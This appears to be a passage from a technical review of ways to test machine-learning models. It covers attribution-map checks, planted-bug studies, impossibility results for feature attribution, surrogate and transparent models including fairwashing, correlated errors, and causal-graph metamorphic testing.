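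*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) judged attribution maps by whether they highlight the right part of the image, and found that larger models did not consistently produce better maps.

A method that fails the randomisation check cannot reveal a fault in the weights. Passing shows only that the map changes when the weights are randomised, so the scores may still be wrong.

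### Four planted bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of bugs. For one, they put every bird in the training pictures against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

The researchers compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that gave all the weight to the background. They used a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score nearly 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient reference, but that reference was built partly from each method's own output.

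The other bugs were harder to see in the maps:

- The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. The map for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as the map from a network trained with the correct label, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99.
- They gave a trained network random weights in its upper layers, as in the 2018 check. Guided Backpropagation and several related methods again showed no change.
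- They fed pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. The gradient maps had a similarity of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothing, although the two rankings of the pixels were uncorrelated.

Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. They rejected most of the faulty models because of wrong predictions, rarely because of the maps. The maps helped somewhat with the background bug. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for the sound model and 2 for the faulty one. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both.

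### A fault that nobody suspects

A tester who sees an attribution map highlighting the sky behind a bird can recognise that the network is relying on the background. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case, in which an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and has no reason to suspect that it relies on a hospital tag.

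The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a signal (a tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) to the pictures of one class. To test whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and measured the percentage that the network then reassigned to the class with the signal. They classed a network as faulty if it reassigned more than 85% of the pictures and as normal if it reassigned fewer than 10%.

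The table gives the visual similarity between maps for the tag. Each range covers four attribution methods.

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on pictures with the tag, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal network on pictures with the tag, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
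| Faulty and normal networks on pictures without the tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The top row is encouraging because the maps show the tag when the picture contains it. The middle row shows that the maps are also prone to false alarms, since they highlighted the tag for the normal networks, which didn't use it. On the dog pictures, plain gradients matched the tag better for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled study with a similar result, in which methods favoured visually striking features even when these had been absent from the training data.

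The bottom row represents a tester who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods fail here. On their own scale, however, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so most methods did produce considerably different maps for the two networks. This difference is of little use to a tester who has no normal network to compare with the faulty one. When the signal was a blurred background, all the methods performed poorly, even if the tester knew what to look for.

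In an accompanying study, 200 people rated how willing they were to deploy each model. Without any explanation, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 out of 5. SmoothGrad maps lowered it to 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible spurious signals. TCAV, which measures how much a network's output depends on a concept that the user defines with examples, was the only method that lowered the rating to 2, and it did so only with the warning.

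*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded with a different way of scoring explanation methods and concluded that some of them may reveal unknown spurious correlations after all. Later work has tried to remove the need for people to read individual maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models across a whole dataset. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automatically searches a vision transformer for features that the model relies on but that rarely occur with the class in an unbiased environment. A person still has to decide what an unbiased environment looks like.

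New methods can also fail in new ways. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted shortcuts at four different rates and measured how the scores for real concepts changed. As a classifier comes to depend on a shortcut, its accuracy on clean pictures falls, and the scores for real concepts should fall too. But for one method, which explains outputs through concepts that people can name, the correlation between that accuracy and the scores was −0.84 on a set of face pictures. When every training picture of the class carried the shortcut, accuracy on clean pictures collapsed but the scores for real concepts rose sharply, which would have led a tester to think that the classifier was relying on those concepts more than before.

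### One score, opposite behaviour

These experiments leave open whether a better method could avoid the errors. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods cannot, at least for one common question. The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Its members have two properties:

- They are complete, meaning that the scores for an input x add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the model's output for x minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
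- They are linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Testers and loan applicants need to know how a model's output responds when one feature changes a little, for instance whether it rises, falls or stays the same. Testers use this to find out whether the model is sensitive to a watermark, and applicants use it to find out what would improve their chances.

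Suppose a credit model uses only income, and outputs 0.6 for an applicant who earns 50,000 and 0.4 for the baseline income of 20,000. Completeness requires the score for income to equal the difference, +0.2. A small raise would help the applicant if the output is still rising at 50,000, hurt if it peaked at 40,000 and is now falling, and make no difference if it is flat from 45,000 upwards. The score is +0.2 in all three cases, so it can't show whether a raise would help.

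Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this is always possible if the class of models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks. For any score and any local behaviour, some model has both. They express the consequence in terms of a test that uses only the scores to choose between two behaviours. If Sens is the share of cases in which it detects one behaviour and Spec the share in which it correctly recognises the other, then in the worst case

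Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both and reaches this limit without using any information about the model. Some researchers use SHAP to draw inferences that the theorem shows are not valid in general. For example, one analysis of clinical trials inferred from scores near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure.

The result doesn't cover linear models, whose behaviour the scores do reveal, or the plain gradient, which gives the correct answer for sufficiently small changes. It also assumes features that can take many values, so it doesn't apply directly to features that record only whether a word is present. A similar mismatch can occur with those features, as with the SHAP score for "good" in "not good".

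To test whether the worst case is rare in practice, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied single features by up to a tenth of their range, and compared the results with what the scores implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. All the methods were near chance on images, but the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, and people usually read an attribution map by region.

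*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports less discouraging results. It tested attribution methods on features inside a language model, using the effects of direct interventions as the ground truth. For small edits to sentiment words, the methods recovered the features' effects better than chance when the edit inserted a word. This is consistent with the theorem. The scores can be informative about particular models, but the theorem gives a tester no way to identify those models.

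Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose that a 5% change in a feature can alter the output by more than 1%, and that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five runs at random values have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of detecting this effect, and they never raise a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together. Testing ten pixels of a watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs.

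### Weight on an irrelevant feature

Even a score that correctly reflects the model's behaviour can mislead. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model has to use age to interpret a reading.

In the following invented version, a healthy person's pressure is 100 plus half their age, and the disease adds 20. Half the patients are aged 30 and half are aged 70, and half of each age group is ill. The model computes pressure − age/2 − 100, which is 20 for everyone who is ill and 0 for everyone else. The last two columns give the SHAP scores, calculated in the usual way by treating the two features as independent.

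| Age | Ill | Pressure | Output | Score for pressure | Score for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | 115 | 0 | −20 | +10 |
| 30 | Yes | 135 | 20 | 0 | +10 |
| 70 | No | 135 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 70 | Yes | 155 | 20 | +20 | −10 |

The model uses age only to remove the part of the pressure that age explains, and its output is unrelated to age. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. For the two patients with a pressure of 135, age receives the only non-zero score. A doctor who sees this score might conclude that the model uses youth as a sign of disease and reject it, even though the model is never wrong about these patients.

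The error here is in the reader's inference. The scores correctly show that age has a weight in the formula, but they don't show what the weight is for. If pressure did not depend on age, the same weight would mean that the model was using age as evidence. To tell the two cases apart, the reader needs to know how the features are related in the world. Similarly, a hiring model with a weight on sex may be exploiting sex or correcting for its effect on another feature. Haufe and colleagues also blame the developers of attribution methods, who rarely state which conclusions a score supports.

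The problem affects gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several other methods. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) found that considering only the highest-scoring features typically doesn't solve it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods did poorly on artificial data in which the relevant features were known. The usual test of faithfulness, deleting a feature and checking whether accuracy falls, would also confirm that age matters, because the model above would be less accurate without it. An oracle like TOKI could therefore raise a false alarm about a correct model.

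### Disagreement and concealment

Haufe and colleagues note that attribution methods often give conflicting results, as SHAP and word omission did for "good", and that measures of faithfulness also differ on which method is best. A company that has to justify a decision could therefore try several methods and present the most favourable explanation.

A dishonest developer can also design the model to deceive the method, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated. LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of an input, many of which look unlike any real input. A developer can add a component that recognises these copies and sends them to a harmless rule, while a discriminatory rule judges real applicants. The scores then describe the harmless rule. The planted-fault experiments above used accidental bugs, so their results don't show how well a method would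 detect a fault that a developer wants to hide.

### When the tester names the suspect

Attribution methods do much better when the tester knows what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) advise testers to choose inputs that contain the suspected signal and compute the scores for the class associated with it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) supports this advice. The researchers added a coloured patch to a varying share of the dog pictures in a training set, then put the patch on pictures of ships. As the share grew, more of the most important pixels fell inside the patch.

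The same approach works for text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a protocol in which researchers plant certain words as shortcuts, confirm that the trained model uses them, and check whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. Adebayo and colleagues report that, in the study that introduced this protocol, a method's success depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. A good result on one classifier may therefore not carry over to another.

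A tester who already suspects a tag may not need an attribution, though. Adebayo and colleagues identified their faulty networks by adding the tag to pictures and counting the changed predictions. This is a metamorphic test, based on the rule that adding a hospital tag should not change the diagnosis. It requires only the model's outputs, and it was reliable enough to be the standard for judging the attributions. A tester can still save time by using an attribution to choose which of many regions to test first.

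### Explanations with a proof

Another response is to replace estimated scores with proofs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of input features a sufficient explanation if, when those features keep their values, no change to the others within a fixed distance ε can alter the predicted class.

The basic algorithm starts with all the features in the set and tries to remove them one at a time. At each step it calls a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's outputs for a range of inputs. The algorithm removes the feature only if the verifier proves that the prediction holds without it. When the algorithm finishes, removing any remaining feature would lose the guarantee.

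Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose three inputs are 0, 1 and 1. The network chooses class 2, with an output of 46 against 15 for class 1. If the last two inputs stay fixed and the first varies from 0 to 1, the output for class 1 stays between 15 and 22 and the output for class 2 between 46 and 55. The ranges don't overlap, so the last two inputs are sufficient to guarantee class 2. A further step shows that the third input alone is sufficient.

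The proofs matter because sampling often returns sets that are not sufficient. Anchors and SIS, two methods that search for sufficient sets by testing examples, found truly sufficient sets for at most 25% of images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figures were 3% and 0%.

But proofs are slow. Verifying a network is NP-complete, so the time can grow exponentially with the network's size, and the algorithm runs a query for every feature. Bassan and colleagues speed up the algorithm by merging neurons that behave alike and using the smaller network wherever its guarantees also hold for the original. An explanation still took about two minutes for a handwritten digit, 20 minutes for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly three hours for a traffic sign.

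On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) tested a network with 17 million parameters, which is still tiny by current standards. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the standard method took about seven hours for each CIFAR-10 picture. It kept 731 of the 1,024 pixels on average, but couldn't show that any of them was needed, because every failed query had timed out. They therefore classed such pixels separately as unknown. For handwritten digits, their version took 74 minutes per image. Of 784 pixels, it found about 207 that could help change the prediction and left about 249 unknown.

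An explanation can miss a shortcut even when its proof is complete. Suppose a network diagnoses a disease whenever an X-ray contains a certain shadow or a hospital tag, one image contains both, and ε is large enough to erase either. If the algorithm tries to remove the tag first, it succeeds, because the shadow alone is enough for the diagnosis. It then has to keep the shadow, and returns it as an explanation that a doctor would accept. If the algorithm starts with the shadow, it returns the tag instead. Both explanations are correct, so whether the tester sees the fault depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features.

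To rule out the tag, the tester can fix the rest of the picture and use the verifier to check whether any change to the tag's pixels would alter the diagnosis. This requires one query instead of hundreds, and a proof would cover every variation within ε, which a metamorphic test cannot do. But the proof would apply only to that picture, and the tester would already have to suspect the tag. The verifier also cannot determine whether a diagnosis should be allowed to depend on a tag. Adebayo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that deciding that a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

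## Transparent models as a second opinion

A transparent model is one that a person can read in full. Unlike a feature attribution, which only scores the parts of an input, it produces an output, so a tester can run it on the same case as an opaque model and compare the results. The meaning of any difference depends on what the transparent model was trained on.

Developers train a surrogate to imitate the opaque model by using that model's outputs as labels, so the surrogate gets no information about real outcomes. An independent transparent model learns from those outcomes instead, such as whether each borrower repaid a loan. Suppose an opaque model wrongly rejects borrowers who have recently moved house. A perfect surrogate rejects them too, so comparing outputs doesn't reveal the error, although someone who reads the surrogate may notice the rule. An independent model may approve these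 borrowers, which gives the tester a disagreement to investigate even if they have read neither model.

### Reading a copy of the model

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) extracts a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, from a random forest that predicts the risk of type 2 diabetes. There were only 404 patients for training, so few real examples reach the tree's lower branches. The algorithm therefore generates artificial patients who meet each branch's conditions and runs the forest on them. It then picks the question that best separates the forest's high-risk predictions from its low-risk ones.

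One branch classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they had any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes, but suggested that the patients had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who may have advised them on lowering their risk. In the records, patients in this group with no earlier visit did have a higher risk than those with one. A clinic that relied on the forest might have withdrawn preventive care from people who needed it. Feature rankings across all patients did not reveal the pattern, because none of the diagnoses in that branch was among the forest's 40 most influential features.

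The tree made the fault readable, but it took the physician's knowledge to expose it. Researchers judge a surrogate by its fidelity, usually the share of cases in which its output matches the opaque model's. Fidelity doesn't measure whether either output is right. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes the same point and recommends assessing fidelity and real-world accuracy separately. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found several surrogates that closely matched a neural network but predicted the real values less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. They had not copied the part of the network's behaviour that made it better than simpler models.

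### Proofs about a copy

A program can also check a decision tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network that controls a game or a machine. As the tree plays, the network supplies the move it would have made in each situation. VIPER then retrains the tree on these moves, giving more weight to situations where a wrong move would do more harm. The researchers call the network "the oracle" because it supplies the moves to copy, although it is also the model whose safety is in doubt.

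In a simplified version of the video game Pong, a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The network played perfectly in 50 test games, and so did a decision tree with 31 nodes. But a solver that covers all starting positions within stated limits found that the tree's paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge. After the researchers added a rule for that case, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

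The original network did not fail from the starting position that the solver had found, and the researchers could not tell whether it failed from others. A proof about the tree is therefore useful only if the tree replaces the network. The standard of correctness, that the paddle must never miss, came from the rules of the game. *In Search of Trees* (2024) uses no network and searches directly for small trees that perform best in a simulated environment.

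### Fairwashing

A dishonest company can choose a surrogate that makes its model look better than it is. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program, LaundryML, that searches for lists of if-then rules with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and a higher β puts more weight on looking fair. The researchers trained a random forest on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The forest's gap between men and women was 13 percentage points. LaundryML found a rule list that agreed with the forest on 90.8% of cases but had a gap of only 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked sex as the forest's second most important feature and the rule list's least important. On criminal records from Florida, the gap between racial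 groups fell from 17 points to 8, but agreement was only 74.8%, which should make an auditor suspicious.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still misstate the gap in approval rates between groups. In an invented example, a bank's model approves 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women. A surrogate copies every decision except that it approves 70 more women. It agrees with the model on 96.5% of cases, yet it reduces the gap from 13 points to 6. An auditor who calculated fidelity separately for each sex would get 100% for men and 93% for women. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes this check, but cautions that any imperfect surrogate will show some difference between groups and that no method rules out fairwashing in general. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that a fairwashed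 surrogate can also justify later decisions that it was not built to explain, which makes detection harder. An auditor who has the bank's actual decisions should measure the gap from those instead of from the surrogate.

### What a disagreement reveals

An independent transparent model can serve as a pseudo-oracle. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, the model under test is wrong in 5% of cases and the transparent model is wrong in 8%. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, so comparing them misses the error.

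| | Errors independent | Both wrong on 3% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.4% | 3% |
| Only the model under test wrong | 4.6% | 2% |
| Only the reference wrong | 7.6% | 5% |
| Total disagreements | 12.2% | 7% |
| Share of the model's errors exposed | 92% | 40% |
| Share of disagreements that are the model's fault | 38% | 29% |

When the transparent model's errors are independent of the tested model's, comparing their outputs exposes nearly all the tested model's mistakes, although most disagreements are false alarms. The comparison misses more than half of the tested model's mistakes if the two models share errors. It also produces fewer disagreements, so the tester might conclude that the tested model has improved even though its error rate has not changed.

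### Why errors coincide

Software engineers once hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

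Of the students' programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. One program failed on 97 inputs, and a program from the other university also failed on 94 of them. If both gave the same wrong results on those 94 inputs, a tester comparing the two would have caught only 3 of the first program's failures.

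About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but fails when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson concluded that, for this problem at least, the programs' errors were not independent. One of several possible reasons they suggested is that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different programmers to the same faults. They did not entirely reject using several versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work showing that several versions can make a system more reliable even when their failures are not independent.

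Learned models can also fail together because they often learn from the same data. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found substantial correlations between models' errors, particularly when the models shared algorithms, training data or an underlying foundation model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two language models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance, since each question had three wrong options. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so choosing a more accurate reference may also mean choosing a less independent one. A vote among many models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model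 on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

These studies compared opaque models with each other, and a short list of rules may well make different mistakes from a neural network. But different kinds of model can make the same mistake when the records they learn from are misleading. In the pneumonia project, the rule learner and the logistic regression both learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, so comparing their outputs would not have exposed the fault.

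### Comparing a copy with an independent model

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, combine both designs to audit proprietary risk scores. They need a table of past cases with each person's features, score and eventual outcome, but they don't need to run the scoring model. From this table they train a surrogate, the "mimic model", to predict the scores, and an "outcome model" to predict what happened. Both have the form

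g(y) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where y is the prediction, g sets its scale, and h₀ is a constant. Each hᵢ is a curve showing how much feature i adds to the prediction, and each hᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Because the models are sums, the researchers can subtract one model's curve from the other's. If the mimic's curve is higher for some group by more than chance would explain, the score gives that group more risk than the outcomes support. An auditor doesn't have to suspect a particular feature beforehand.

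The researchers first tried the method on scores whose inputs they knew. For a simple score used to study police stops in New York, the mimic model recovered the three weights (3, 1 and 1) and gave every other feature a weight of zero. For a score from the Chicago police, the mimic gave weight to the eight features that the police said they used and none to eight others.

They then audited COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Earlier offences had similar effects in the mimic and outcome models. But compared with the actual outcomes, the mimic overestimated risk for African Americans and women, and underestimated it for white people, men, and people aged 18 or 19.

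These differences don't prove that COMPAS is at fault. The mimic's typical error was about 2 points on a ten-point scale, and even a random forest did no better, so the table probably lacks information that COMPAS uses. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the two models should make their larger errors on the same people. Their errors did correlate slightly for COMPAS (0.10 to 0.13), but the correlation was close to zero for the other three scores studied. The outcomes are also an imperfect reference because they may reflect past discrimination against African Americans.

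A surrogate model that uses race doesn't show that COMPAS uses it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate can reproduce the scores from race even if COMPAS never had that information. Tan and colleagues deliberately include race because they want to find bias in the scores, whichever features produced it.

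### Replacing the opaque model

Rudin mainly proposes using transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. A surrogate that matched an opaque model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, so a surrogate used alongside an opaque model must misdescribe it somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the surrogate is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't know whether a particular explanation is one of the wrong ones. Anyone looking for a fault also has to debug two models instead of one.

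Rudin argues that transparent models are not necessarily less accurate on data in tables with meaningful columns, although many developers assume they are. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules are about as accurate on the Florida data. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. CORELS, the algorithm that found these rules, minimises the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. LaundryML is a modified version of CORELS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the models and correcting the data improved it significantly.

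*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that a problem often has many almost equally accurate models, so developers can look for a readable one among them. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate transparent model exists. A milder rule would require developers to report how accurate the transparent alternatives are.

Rudin concedes that some applications may need an opaque model, but had not encountered one at the time of writing. Later results on tabular data are mixed. *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be interpretable, was more accurate than standard transparent models on nearly all the datasets tested, so the simplest models are sometimes less accurate. According to Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, the best results now come from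 opaque foundation models. They changed the last layer of such models so that every prediction is a weighted average of the labels of past cases, and accuracy on 55 datasets stayed about the same. A reader can see which past cases influenced a prediction, but the layers that determine their weights are still opaque.

Photographs and free text are harder because a few rules about single pixels or words can't capture their content. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues, in reply to Rudin, that developers should refine explanations of opaque models and test them systematically instead of abandoning them. Developers could also keep a weak transparent model as a second opinion, but it would produce many false alarms. If the reference in the earlier example erred on 20% of cases, independently of the model, it would expose 80% of the model's errors. But the two would disagree on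 23% of cases, and only about one in six of those disagreements would come from an error by the model.

### A test for transparency

People usually count regressions and decision trees as transparent whatever their size, even though a tree can be far too large for anyone to follow. One that VIPER extracted for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a criterion that a developer can demonstrate and a regulator can check.

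To show that a model is inherently explainable, a developer can represent it as a graph of computing steps and divide the graph into parts. The developer must state what each part does, covering every step, and give evidence such as a mathematical derivation or an experiment that removes the part. The developer must also explain, with evidence, how the parts combine, up to the whole model. Such an explanation is sufficient but not necessary, so a model without one may still be explainable.

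A regression with five features is easy to understand. With 10,000 features, the developer can still describe each coefficient, but knowing that the features' effects are added together gives a reader little understanding unless the features fall into meaningful groups. The structure of a dense neural network doesn't indicate which subsets of its connections do something meaningful, and even a network with 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ subsets.

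The criterion still relies partly on intuition. The statement that 10,000 features add up meets both coverage requirements and fails only because the intended audience would probably not find it helpful. Developers and regulators have to agree on who that audience is and what it understands.

Merry and colleagues applied the criterion to PREDICT, which about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They wrote statements about its 12 predictors, four groups of predictors and the whole model. One is that each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7 to 8%. A doctor can compare this figure with medical knowledge, but the criterion requires only evidence that the statement is true of the model. A model that treated asthma as protective would therefore also pass if its developers described that effect accurately.

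## Causal graphs as specifications for tests

A doctor who knows how asthma, treatment and death are related can object to a model that treats asthma as protective. An expert can write such knowledge down as a causal graph before anyone sees the model's output, and a program can turn the graph into tests. The graph then works as a specification of how the system ought to behave.

### The Causal Testing Framework

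*Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (Clark, Prifling and colleagues, 2022) presents a method of this kind for scientific simulations. The programs tested include Covasim, which simulates the spread of COVID-19 and has informed policy in several countries. Covasim has 64 input parameters, gives different results on different runs, and can take hours to finish. Nobody knows the correct number of infections for a given scenario, but an epidemiologist knows that a more transmissible virus should cause more infections.

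A test in the Causal Testing Framework has five steps:

1. The tester draws a causal graph of the inputs and outputs that matter in a chosen scenario.
2. The tester picks a change to an input and states its expected effect on an output, such as a rise, a fall, no change or a specific amount.
3. A program searches the graph for variables that could distort the comparison and must therefore be adjusted for.
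4. The program estimates the effect from test runs, with a 95% confidence interval.
5. The program compares the estimate with the expectation, and the test passes or fails.

This is a metamorphic test, which normally requires new runs, and many of them if the results are partly random. The framework can also use existing runs made for another purpose, in which several inputs changed at once.

### Adjusting for rain

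Suppose a tester has logs from a car's braking system and expects strong braking to shorten the stopping distance. The numbers are invented.

| | Dry road | Wet road | Share of tests on dry roads | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak braking | 40 m | 60 m | 80% | 44 m |
| Strong braking | 30 m | 50 m | 20% | 46 m |

Strong braking shortens the stopping distance by 10 m on both wet and dry roads. But most of the strong-braking tests took place on wet roads, where stopping distances are longer. The raw average is therefore 2 m higher with strong braking, and the system wrongly fails the test.

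The graph for these logs has three arrows: from rain to braking, from rain to stopping distance, and from braking to stopping distance. Rain is a confounder, a common cause of the variable that the tester wants to change and the outcome. It would link braking and distance in the data even if the brakes did nothing. The program removes this link by comparing weak and strong braking separately on each kind of road, then weighting the two differences by how common each kind is:

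effect = Σ P(Z = z) × [ E(Y | X = strong, Z = z) − E(Y | X = weak, Z = z) ]

Y is the stopping distance, X is the braking and Z is the state of the road. The sum is over dry and wet roads. With equal numbers of weak-braking and strong-braking tests, half of the tests were on dry roads. The effect is 0.5 × (30 − 40) + 0.5 × (50 − 60) = −10 m, so the test passes.

Confounding can also hide a fault. Suppose a defect makes strong braking lengthen every stop by 5 m, from 40 m to 45 m on dry roads and from 60 m to 65 m on wet ones. If 80% of the strong-braking tests are now on dry roads and 80% of the weak-braking tests are on wet ones, the average stopping distance is 49 m for strong braking and 56 m for weak braking, so the defective system passes a test that doesn't adjust for road conditions.

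The program uses the back-door criterion to choose which variables to adjust for. Together, these variables must block every path between input and output that begins with an arrow into the input, and the input must not affect any of them. Adjusting for everything in the log would therefore be a mistake. For example, the car's speed one second into the stop depends on the braking, so comparing only stops with the same speed at that moment would remove much of the effect the tester wants to measure.

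The logs also have to cover the relevant combinations. If they contained no strong braking on dry roads, the program could only extrapolate the 30 m from other tests.

### Tests from arrows and missing arrows

In the original framework, the tester writes every expectation by hand. In *Metamorphic Testing with Causal Graphs*, Clark, Foster and colleagues (2023) generate the expectations from the graph. For each pair of variables in which the second is not an input, their algorithm runs the system with random values, changes the first variable, holds fixed any others that could carry or distort its influence, and runs the system again. The second variable should change if the graph has an arrow to it from the first, and stay the same otherwise.

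Suppose a tester can set the braking, the road and the car's paint colour, and the graph has arrows to stopping distance from only the first two. The algorithm produces three tests: changing the braking should change the distance, changing the road should change it, and changing the colour should not. The rule that a hospital tag should not change a diagnosis has the same form as the colour test, because it reflects a missing arrow from tag to diagnosis.

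An arrow doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative, or how large it is. The defective system in which strong braking always increases the stopping distance would pass all three tests unless the tester also specified that the distance should fall. Clark and colleagues therefore limit their claims to structural bugs, which add or remove a dependency. Such bugs are common, and in a collection of 395 bugs from Java programs, the fixes for 228 included at least one change of this type.

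The tests catch every structural bug if the graph is perfect and every change in a cause also changes its effect. The second condition often fails, because a program may use a variable only in one branch of an if-then statement. The researchers generated 1,440 random programs and planted faults that added or removed a dependency. For graphs with 20 variables, one test per pair of variables caught about 97% of the faults in the simplest programs and 68% in the most complex. With ten tests per pair, the average stayed at 98% or more.

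### Case studies on simulations and Java programs

The two papers report six case studies.

| System under test | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generator of random line patterns | 1,000 runs, a fifth of what the conventional method used | An expectation was wrong for small patterns |
| Model of a heart cell | 200 runs | All the expected effects appeared |
| Covasim, vaccinating the elderly first | 240 controlled runs | A new bug |
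| Covasim, a more transmissible virus | About 200 runs, compared with 9,360 for the conventional method | Effects in 156 places, with a typical error of 6% |
| Java method that computes a weighted variance | 18 relations from the graph | Caught a known bug |
| Java method that formats dates | 12 relations from the graph | Caught a known bug and an error in the graph |

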